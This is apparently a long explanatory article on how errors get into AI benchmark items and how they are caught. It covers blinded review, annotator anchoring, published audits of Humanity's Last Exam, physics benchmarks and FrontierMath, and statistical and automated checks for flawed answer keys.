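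Godlee and colleagues' result is the most relevant to a benchmark because they measured how many errors reviewers found instead of editors' opinions. Their reviewers worked with or without the authors' names, and with or without a request to sign the report. The groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 of the eight weaknesses, with no significant difference between them. Hiding the names cut the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection by about half, although blinded reviewers found no fewer weaknesses.

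Later experiments confirm that authors' names can sway reviewers. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, then little known, showing one name or neither. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48% who saw no name and 65% who saw only Inoua's. People are also more willing to review papers by famous authors, which could have distorted the comparison. The team therefore took people who had agreed to review without seeing a name and randomly assigned them to the three versions, as *Pandora's Box* explains.

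Huber's experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame, and effects in ordinary settings are smaller. In 2025 Pleskac and colleagues reported a trial with 530 conference abstracts, each reviewed both with and without names. Visible names raised senior researchers' scores by 0.19 standard deviations per step in rank. Neither set of scores predicted the quality of the accepted talks. Blank's older study at the *American Economic Review* found that hiding names lowered the acceptance rate from 14.1% to 10.6%, the opposite direction from the *BMJ* trial. Boudreau concludes that author identity clearly affects evaluations, but that nobody has shown that blinding makes them more accurate.

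Okike and colleagues sent 119 reviewers a fabricated surgical paper containing five subtle errors, either under the names of two prestigious surgeons or with no names (The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016) gives the sample size). The results suggested that the names influenced reviewers' ratings (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016), but Boudreau lists the experiment among the trials in which the reviewers' reports hardly differed.

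Hiding writers' names should therefore matter most when benchmark reviewers give an overall opinion, such as whether a question is important or realistic, as BizCompass asked its reviewers to do. There is less reason to expect it to reveal more wrong answer keys. It is still worth doing, because it takes little effort on an online platform and protects junior writers from unfair rejection. However, it is unlikely to work in a small team, where reviewers can easily guess who wrote a question. Blank's reviewers guessed the author correctly in about 46% of cases even in a large discipline, and each of SAKE's three authors had only two colleagues to choose from.

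### What a visible answer does to the reviewer

None of these trials tested hiding an answer key from reviewers, because journal papers do not have one. The closest experiments come from data annotation, in which people label texts. An annotator who sees a suggested label is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees the answer key. Both risk anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one is given.

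Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran the best test so far, a preregistered experiment with 410 paid online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston and chose the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either listed under the text or already highlighted on the form.

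Workers who saw the suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. They were also more confident in their answers than those who worked alone, but they saved no time. For the New York texts, workers spent 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Carelessness does not seem to explain the anchoring, since about 12% of answers to simple comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups.

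Five people labelled each quotation and the majority decided, but the language model's suggestions still influenced the final labels. Majority voting removes errors that people make independently, but not errors they all pick up from the same source. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as an answer key, the language models scored significantly higher. These results should worry benchmark builders, because a model that drafts an answer key and later takes the test can score higher simply because reviewers accepted its suggestions. In both SALUTE and Xpertbench, specialists checked material that a language model had drafted.

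The size of the effect will not carry over directly to benchmark review. The workers were not specialists, and identifying themes in a conversation is partly a matter of taste. An actuary who knows how to calculate a reserve has a firmer basis for rejecting a wrong figure. But the workers saw only labels, while a benchmark reviewer often sees a fellow expert's full worked solution, which is much more persuasive.

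A 1977 experiment by Mahoney suggests that specialists, too, check a paper less carefully when its results support its hypothesis. Mahoney sent behavioural scientists versions of one paper with the same methods but different results, and planted an internal contradiction. About 71% of reviewers noticed the contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only 31% did when the results supported it. The evidence is thin, with 67 reviews spread over five versions, but an answer key that looks right could easily have the same effect on someone checking the reasoning behind it.

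Annotation teams deal with anchoring in different ways. *ROBoto2* (2025), a system for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, shows experts all of a model's output and lets them change any part. Its developers can count the changes, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the output influenced the answers experts left unchanged. A low correction rate could therefore mean that the model was right or that the experts deferred to it.

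In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first judged 40 texts while seeing a model's labels, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. The team then tried a blind round, but returned to visible labels for another 160 texts. That may be reasonable for producing labels cheaply, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the labels are right.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies speakers' attributes from text in several languages, has a better arrangement, in which annotators record their own judgment before seeing the model's output. An expert then re-examines cases where the two disagree. This keeps the first judgment independent while still using the model's help. In several cases the model was right about something the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which pointed to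 a vegetarian speaker. Benchmark reviewers follow the same order when they solve an item blind and then see the answer key.

No published trial appears to have compared blind with open review of benchmark items. The case for hiding the answer key rests on these related experiments and on the fact that a reviewer who has to find an answer cannot skip the reasoning. It is stronger than the case for hiding names, which did not help reviewers catch more errors in a direct test, but hiding the key has never been tested as directly.

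Such a trial would be cheap. A builder could recruit 12 specialists, showing six of them the answer key from the start and having the other six solve each item before seeing it. If each specialist reviewed 100 items, ten of them with planted wrong keys, each group would have 60 chances to catch an error. That is enough to detect a difference between catch rates of 30% and 60%, though more reviewers would be safer because individuals vary so much. The builder should also record minutes per item and false alarms on sound items, since blind solving could find more errors and still be a poor use of expensive expert time.

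## Outside audits of released benchmarks

Nobody has run that trial, but several teams have rechecked benchmarks after publication and counted the flawed items that the original reviewers let through. Outside auditors have no stake in the questions and can spend longer on each item than a reviewer with thousands to read. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of very difficult academic questions, has had the most audits. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

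### Prizes, a filter and a five-minute rule

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from specialists in many fields. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Writers first had to test each question on several leading models, and the submission system accepted it only if the models failed. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers, and the team published 2,500.

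The prizes and the filter together gave writers an incentive to keep changing a question until the models failed it. Making the problem harder will get it past the models, but so will making the wording vague or introducing a mistake into the answer. The writer may not notice such a flaw, because the models fail either way. The filter also raises the proportion of questions with wrong answer keys. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the questions that reached reviewers.

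The reviewers were therefore the main defence against wrong answer keys, but their instructions excused them from fully checking a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Even at five minutes each, one pass through 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours, which explains the limit. But most questions that the best models get wrong take longer than five minutes to check, so the exemption covered the questions that most needed checking. The team could have fully checked only the 2,500 finalists. At one hour per question and $100 an hour, that would have cost $250,000, half the prize fund.

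Some errors would have taken less than five minutes to find. In one example from Ansari and colleagues, a question about the angles between four stars asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for one pair of stars to 1 − cos θ for another. The answer key gave −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The writer had derived the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line, which should have given 2 − √2. A physicist who questioned the key would have rejected it at once, so the reviewers probably either skipped it or trusted it.

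### A 29% error rate and the builders' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published the first audit to get wide attention. It covered HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the team combined human review with AI analysis, compared the answers with published research, and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

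Published research is a useful standard for checking answer keys because anyone can look up the paper that contradicts one, but it is less reliable for questions like these. HLE's builders asked for questions that a quick internet search could not answer, so a few keys may rest on laboratory experience or on recent results that older papers contradict. "Misleading" is also broader than "wrong", since it can include an answer that holds only under an assumption the question leaves out, although such an item is still flawed.

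Phan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report lower figures from their own checks. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of items overall and with 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if a single reviewer's disagreement is enough to count an item. They argue that questions this specialised need several reviewers, and that the question's author should have a chance to answer objections before anyone declares an error.

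The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's 29%, even though the two teams examined somewhat different questions. Much of the apparent gap between their estimates may therefore come from the counting rule.

Letting question writers reply to critics is reasonable. Experts who tried GPQA, an older set of hard science questions, apparently got many sound items wrong, and a writer can point a critic to the step they missed. But HLE's question writers had money at stake and are listed as contributors to the paper, so they were not neutral. If a specialist accepts the answer key only after the writer explains what the question meant, the key may be right, but the question is underspecified. The writer's reply should therefore address only whether the key follows from the question as written.

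### Sound, repaired and uncertain items

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba went further in February 2026 and tried to repair the whole benchmark. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer key and worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each item eight times, and another model compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then reviewed this evidence and passed an item only if they had positive grounds to think that both the question and the key were right. They approved 668 of the 2,500 items in this first stage.

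In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to items that looked fixable, correcting the question first, then the solution, then the answer key. Models suggested further versions. The in-house experts then chose or combined the proposals, requiring each item to still test what its author intended, and certified 1,143 repaired items. The other 689 remain uncertain, each with a note on what kind of specialist could settle it.

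The 27% figure understates how much of HLE was sound. The auditors often labelled an answer "uncertain" because they lacked the means to decide. Among the physics, engineering and humanities items that did not pass the first stage, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers got this label. Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which the grader never uses, so they do not affect scores.

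Readers can use the published scores, which cover text-only items, to estimate how many repairs mattered. In the table, "repaired" means that the question or answer key changed.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
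| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Apart from random variation between runs, only repaired items can raise a model's total score. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the repaired items and 9.95 points overall, so these items make up about 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the full set. Estimates from the other six models range from 24% to 29%. About a quarter of HLE's text-only items therefore had a question or answer key that experts could show to be faulty and then fix. If every uncertain item were also flawed, the share would be a little over half.

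The biology results also support FutureHouse's findings. Among the biology and medicine items that did not pass the first stage, 38.2% had an invalid answer. If this subject had the same pass rate as the whole benchmark, about 28% of all biology and medicine keys were wrong. Most of these were plain mistakes. One key gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage that causes a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of most of the muscles that move the eye. The experts changed it to the midbrain, which contains the oculomotor nerve's nucleus.

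Other repairs are easier to dispute. One HLE item concerns speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each word, and a target model accepts it with a probability equal to the target's probability for that word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The item asks how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the mathematical result. The writer may have intended the item to test hardware knowledge, in which case the new key tests something simpler. Neither stage includes asking the writer.

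Correcting the items left the seven models in the same order on the full set, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. The gaps between scores changed more, with GPT-5.2 trailing Gemini by 7.1 points before the corrections and 4.9 after. The models also appeared better calibrated. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected items, because it had given high confidence to many answers that the old keys marked wrong.

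The repaired items were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of them correctly but, by the same arithmetic, only about 40% of the others. The adversarial filter would explain this, because only the sound questions had to be too hard for the models of the time. Alternatively, experts who saw the models' answers may have changed some answer keys to agree with them, much as the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment adopted suggested labels. Qwen3-Max gained less than four of the six other models did, so there is no sign that Alibaba favoured its own model.

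### Six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, led from Yale University, released an audit of six physics benchmarks. They asked whether physicists would agree that models are as weak at physics as the published scores suggest. Three of the benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, contain mostly exercises and exam-style problems. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics, the physics part of HLE; CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and other condensed matter; and CritPt, on research problems from across physics.

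Reviewers examined questions from their own subfields. On four of the benchmarks, they examined only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a preliminary run. They examined every question in CMT-Benchmark and all 56 CritPt questions for which they had a suitable specialist. They then attributed each error to the item, the grader or the model. A dash means no item-by-item grading records were available.

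| Benchmark | Questions covered | Flawed item | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | – | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | – | 5 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 608 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 errors (6%) came from the model, while 63% came from the items and 31% from the graders. Nearly all the grader errors occurred in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare formulas. In one PRISM-Physics problem about a diver slowing down under water, the grader gave no credit to a four-part answer that matched the key in every part.

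#### The Kitaev question

One CritPt item shows how a specialist can write a flawed question without making a physics error. The item is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which magnetic spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb and each interacts with three neighbours. The question sets the strength of all three kinds of interaction to 1, describes a small lattice, and asks for the number of lowest-energy states, how many of them are in a particular class, and their energy to three decimal places.

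It does not give the formula for the energy. Physicists write a spin in two common ways, as a Pauli matrix σ, whose possible values are +1 and −1, or as a spin operator S = σ/2, whose values are +½ and −½. Each interaction multiplies two spins together, so

*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ = (σᵢ/2)(σⱼ/2) = σᵢσⱼ/4

With the strength fixed at 1, every term in the energy is four times as large in the first convention as in the second, so a correct calculation can give −8 in the first and −2 in the second. The counts of states are the same in both, but a model that uses a different convention from the answer key still fails the item because its energy does not match.

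The reviewer repaired the question by adding the full energy formula in Pauli matrices, including its minus signs. The problem is no easier, since the model must still find the lowest energy of the whole lattice. The original wording was ambiguous, as in Ms Lin's insurance claim, where "took out" could refer to either of two dates. Someone who always uses Pauli matrices will not notice the omission, and neither will a reviewer from the same research group.

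#### What the higher scores mean

Scores rose sharply on all three benchmarks with original questions. Each figure below is the average of four attempts, except the earlier CritPt scores, which the testing company Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

| Benchmark | Questions, before → after | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
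| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

These rises have different causes. The auditors looked for flaws only among the HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and they deleted the flawed questions instead of repairing them, which was almost certain to raise the model's score. The model gave about 96 right answers per attempt on the original 202 questions and about 91 on the remaining 116, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions. The higher score is justified if the 86 deletions were, but it is not further evidence that they were. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the question set changed and add that the model often gave the correct answer to a deleted question whose answer key was wrong.

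CMT-Benchmark is a stronger test, because the auditors repaired 29 of its 30 flawed questions and deleted only one. GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 31 right answers to 43 on nearly the same set, with the same grader. Some repairs may have given away too much, though. One question about a chain of magnetic spins asked which of four statements were true. The repaired version states that the chain is one-dimensional, limits one statement to a special case, and replaces a quantity in another with a related one. The answer key changed from two true statements to three. The corrections are sensible, but another physicist might have rewritten the question differently.

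Repairing questions accounts for only a small part of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise on CritPt. The official answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% against these answers with the original wording, up from 32.3%, and 87.5% after the repairs. The 14 missing problems cannot explain the jump, because the model would have scored 66% on the full 70 even if it had failed all of them. Either the official grader rejects many correct answers or many official answers are wrong, and outsiders can't tell which while those answers stay secret.

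A separate check by Anthropic, which makes Claude, supports this finding. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements and that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic has an interest in high scores, but the Yale-led team reached a similar conclusion with its own physicists. In scientific programming, *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial increase in scores after experts corrected the SciCode benchmark.

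#### How reliable the auditors were

Two of the physicists reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions from the first four benchmarks, and they chose different labels for 56 (29%). In 34 of those cases, they disagreed only about whether the item or the grader was at fault. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in the other 22, or 11% of the 196 questions. A third review settled each disagreement.

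The finding about HLE-Physics holds despite these disputes. The 86 flawed items are 43% of the 202 questions, and the true share is probably higher because nobody examined the 104 that the model got right. At most 24 of the 86 had been disputed, and excluding them would leave 62 flawed items, or 31% of the questions.

The AI help that reviewers received is a more serious concern. For these four benchmarks, two doctoral students reviewed each question. Both saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before choosing a label, so they could have anchored on the same text. The procedure for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark was better in this respect because reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any official solution, but only one specialist examined each problem.

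### FrontierMath's builders check their own work

The research group Epoch AI found a similar result in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days. It finished the original collection in 2025, with 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 very hard ones in Tier 4. The original checks included blind peer review, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru.

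A notice dated 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that human reviewers would check the flags. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
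| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share is higher than the first, so the human review evidently did not dismiss most of the AI's flags, although the final share may also include less serious errors. The hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty than the others, but they were much harder to fix. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

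Scores rose here too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in mathematical ability. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm's blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the hardest tier and that the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. As with HLE, the errors distorted estimates of the models' abilities more than comparisons between them.

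Outsiders could hardly have done this audit, because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the 338 remaining problems private so that developers cannot train on them. This leaves corrections to Epoch AI and the few people it trusts. Errors in public problems can also go unreported. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense as written. Apparently nobody had told the problem's author, who agreed and had it fixed.

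### Why the error rates differ

The audits found flaws in about 15% to 60% of items. For *HLE-Verified*, the table uses the estimate derived from its scores above.

| Audit | Items | What counts as flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | HLE overall | Experts disagree | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | HLE biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
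| FutureHouse | HLE text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published research | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | HLE text-only items | Experts repaired the question or key | About 26% |
| Ansari and colleagues | HLE-Physics, text only | Faulty question or key | At least 43% |
| Ansari and colleagues | CritPt, 56 problems | Faulty question | 38% |
| Ansari and colleagues | CMT-Benchmark | Faulty question or key | 60% |
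| Epoch AI | FrontierMath | Problem needed correction or removal | 42% |

Some of this depends on what counts as an error. An early second review of 35 FrontierMath problems, which systems-analysis.ru also describes, found 2 with wrong answers and 6 with missing assumptions. The error rate is 6% counting only wrong answers and up to 23% counting missing assumptions too. The Kitaev question would probably pass a comparison with published research, because papers use both conventions, but the physicists rightly counted it as flawed.

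Sampling can change the measured flaw rate even more. Of the 98 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed repeatedly, 86 (88%) were flawed, but that rate is weak evidence about the questions it answered correctly. Dividing those 86 by all 202 questions in the set gives a minimum flaw rate of 43%. A small random sample represents the benchmark fairly but leaves a wide margin of error. With 8 flawed problems out of 35, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 39%.

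An audit's reported flaw rate depends on how many experts review each item and how many must object for it to count as flawed. Suppose 20% of items are flawed, and three reviewers working independently each object to 60% of the flawed items and 5% of the sound ones. If one objection is enough, the audit's flaw rate is 30%. If two are required, the same reviews give 14%. The gap between the HLE builders' 18% and 25% may have arisen in the same way, so an audit should publish the number of reviewers who objected to each item as well as the final rate.

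The right of reply is the hardest difference to quantify. HLE's builders want question writers to answer objections, while the outside teams apparently decided without asking them. Replies would probably have lowered the outside rates somewhat, but they can also confirm an objection, as when the writer of the FrontierMath sample problem admitted the error. An auditor could collect blind answers first, then show the question writer the objections and let a third specialist decide. Publishing the rate before and after the replies would show how many objections rested on a misunderstanding.

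None of these audits covered insurance, and HLE is a poor guide to a benchmark such as CUFEInse, whose builders describe no adversarial filter. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics are a closer match because they contain mostly ordinary exercises. At least 13% of the audited questions in PHYBench, 26% in PRISM-Physics and 18% in UGPhysics were flawed. Some of the flaws seem to have been introduced when exercises were converted into benchmark questions. One PRISM-Physics question about an electron's time of flight offers three options but gives no distance, speed or energy, presumably because an earlier part of the original exercise supplied them. Insurance benchmarks made by splitting old exam papers into separate questions could have the same flaw.

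## Finding flawed questions from model answers and automated checks

Most of these audits needed a specialist to review every question, which few builders could afford for a benchmark as large as CUFEInse. Ansari and colleagues saved time on some physics sets by reviewing only the questions that one strong model repeatedly failed. Answers from many models can narrow the search further, because a flawed question tends to produce an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers.

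### When weak models beat strong ones

Suppose ten models take a benchmark, and a researcher separates the five with the highest total scores from the five with the lowest. On a sound item, the stronger group should usually do at least as well as the weaker one. On one item the reverse happens:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest models | 1 | 4 |
| Five weakest models | 4 | 1 |

The correlation between being in the stronger group and getting the item right is

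(1 × 1 − 4 × 4) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5) = −15 / 25 = −0.6

Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a sound question normally has a positive one. The question about Ms Lin's claim would have a negative correlation if the lawyer corrected the question but not its answer key. Strong models would correctly answer $0 and lose the point, while weak models that counted from the wrong date would gain it.

The item is worth checking, but a score of −0.6 does not prove that it is flawed. If five of the ten models get an item right and ability makes no difference, there is about a 10% chance that at most one of the five comes from the stronger group. An item on a skill unrelated to the rest of the test can therefore score as low as one with a wrong answer key.

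### Fifty suspects per benchmark

Truong and colleagues built a review procedure on this idea. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its mean score. If the mean captures everything a benchmark reveals about a model, all the items must measure a single ability, and the chance of a right answer must rise with that ability on every item. Models that get one item right should then be at least as likely as the others to get any other item right. Three statistics identify items that break this rule:

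- Item-total correlation compares the results on one item with the models' total scores, much as in the example above.
- Item scalability measures how far an item's results rise and fall with those of all the other items, relative to what chance would produce.
- Tetrachoric correlation compares two items at a time and tries to recover the information lost when an answer counts only as right or wrong.

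Tetrachoric correlation assumes that each model has a hidden level of performance on each item, that these levels follow a bell curve across models, and that a model gets an item right if its level passes a threshold. It is the correlation between two items' hidden levels that would best reproduce the observed results. Suppose 80 models answer two items: 30 get both right, 30 get both wrong, 10 get only the first right and 10 only the second. The ordinary correlation is 0.5, but the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.71. Reviewers start with the items whose average tetrachoric correlation with all the others is unusually low.

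The team used the answers of 40 to 91 models from HELM, a public leaderboard, to flag 50 possibly flawed items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, expert review found real flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%). For comparison, an earlier clean-up had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K items as invalid, so a random sample of 50 would include about four invalid ones.

The expert who reviewed the flagged GSM8K items also found 16 invalid ones that the earlier clean-up had missed. Some of these may be grader errors, which the earlier team did not look for. In one item about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places.

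Other flaws came from converting old exams. In a Thai grammar question, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct option. An econometrics question referred to "question 21", which the model was not given.

The 84% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The experts apparently saw only flagged items, so they had reason to expect a flaw in each one. Mixing in some unflagged items would have shown how often they objected only because they expected a flaw. The figure also leaves out any flawed items ranked below the top 50. On GSM8K, each statistic found many of the known flaws near the top of its ranking and far fewer further down, and different statistics found different flaws.

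The method also needs a large and varied set of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. CUFEInse's published results cover 11 models, four of which are versions of Qwen3.

### Fitting a curve to each item

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, modelled each item separately. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that relate a test-taker's ability to the chance of a right answer. Their version has four parameters for each item:

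chance of a right answer = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For a normal item, *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets the point by guessing, and *d* is the chance that a very strong model gets the point. The table shows two invented items with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.

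| | *c* | *d* | Weak model (θ = −2) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item with four options | 0.25 | 1 | 26% | 99% |
| Item with a wrong key | 0.50 | 0 | 49% | 1% |

The audit fits a curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. It flags the item if the second curve fits the answers better, which means that stronger models agree with the answer key less often.

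Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which response to a prompt is better, and three contain science or mathematics questions. The audit flagged 874 items. Excluding items with more than one defensible answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

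A 3% problem rate among the approximately 18,300 unflagged items amounts to roughly 550 problem items. The flagged items included about 710, so the audit missed around two in five of all problem items.

Reviewing 21,000 items by hand was impractical, so these figures rest on labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each key. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 correctly identified many errors but sometimes defended a key when the choice was a matter of taste.

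Benchmark builders can get most of the benefit without fitting curves. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models contradict the answer key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The number of models matters more than the formula. The curve method had 98% precision in its top 100 items with all 114 models, but only 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

Some of the wrong keys repeated older mistakes. One item asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but the original GSM8K key was 150. The multiple-choice version kept 150 as the key and did not include 240 among the options.

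Wrong keys can also help identify models that were trained on the test items. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the keys that the audit marked as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model's training data may have included the benchmark items, but outsiders cannot check because its developers have not released the data.

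### Replacing wrong options with city names

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced every wrong option with the name of a city, which should make the right answer obvious. An item that models still get wrong may be flawed. In tests of three small models on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, average accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%.

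Song and Park reviewed the 30 items that the models still failed and found that the test had caused 21 of the failures. In 15 cases, the question asked for an exception, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", so any city was a correct answer. In six more, a city was a plausible answer. The remaining nine failures pointed to possible flaws in the items, including three wrong answer keys.

The method also missed most known flaws. Experts on another project, MMLU-Redux, had already checked 373 of the items and found nine flawed. The city test flagged two of the nine, or 22%, and no sound items. Adding a language model to judge whether the question and options were clear raised the share to 44%, but the combined check also flagged seven sound items. Because there were only nine flaws, the true share for the combined check could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 79%.

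Low detection of wrong keys is unsurprising, because the method replaces every option except the key, including the correct answer. If the insurer owes Ms Lin nothing but the key is "$300,000", and "Lima", "Oslo" and "Nairobi" replace "$0" and the other options, almost any model will choose $300,000.

Tests that alter items can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report that their own program was meant to change how the options were labelled, but on two benchmarks none of its changes reached the models. The unchanged results could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the models were robust.

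### BenchMarker's three checks

Builders can also have language models inspect the items. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, automated three checks and applied them to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks:

- For leaks, a program searches the web for each question and its answer, and a language model decides whether the item itself appears in the results.
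- For shortcuts, three models see only the options, choose one, and guess what the question was. An item has a shortcut if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question.
- For writing errors, language models check each item against 19 rules from the educational tradition described earlier.

The question a model guesses from the answer options helps distinguish answers based on lucky cues from those based on real knowledge. A model that sees "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can" may work out that the question is about recycling, which takes some understanding. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models chose the correct answer from the options alone on 83% of items, but only 6% counted as shortcuts once the guessed questions were taken into account.

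#### How well the checks agree with people

Balepur and colleagues compared language models' verdicts with about 8,000 human judgments. The table gives the best general-purpose model for each check. The "simple rule" always gives the more common answer.

| Check | Accuracy | Accuracy of the simple rule | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
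| Writing errors in student exams | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

High accuracy, like raw agreement between reviewers, means little when flaws are rare, and only about 7% of the judgments on student exams involved a broken rule. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, Moore and Diana (2026) point out the same problem with an older tool. Its accuracy was 94.1%, only slightly higher than the 93.1% it would have achieved by never reporting an error. Moore helped develop both tools, which makes the criticism more credible.

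The checks are better for comparing benchmarks than for showing that a single question is flawed. The leak check probably undercounts leaks, because its search service returned fewer pages than the human annotators could find.

#### Better written but more often online

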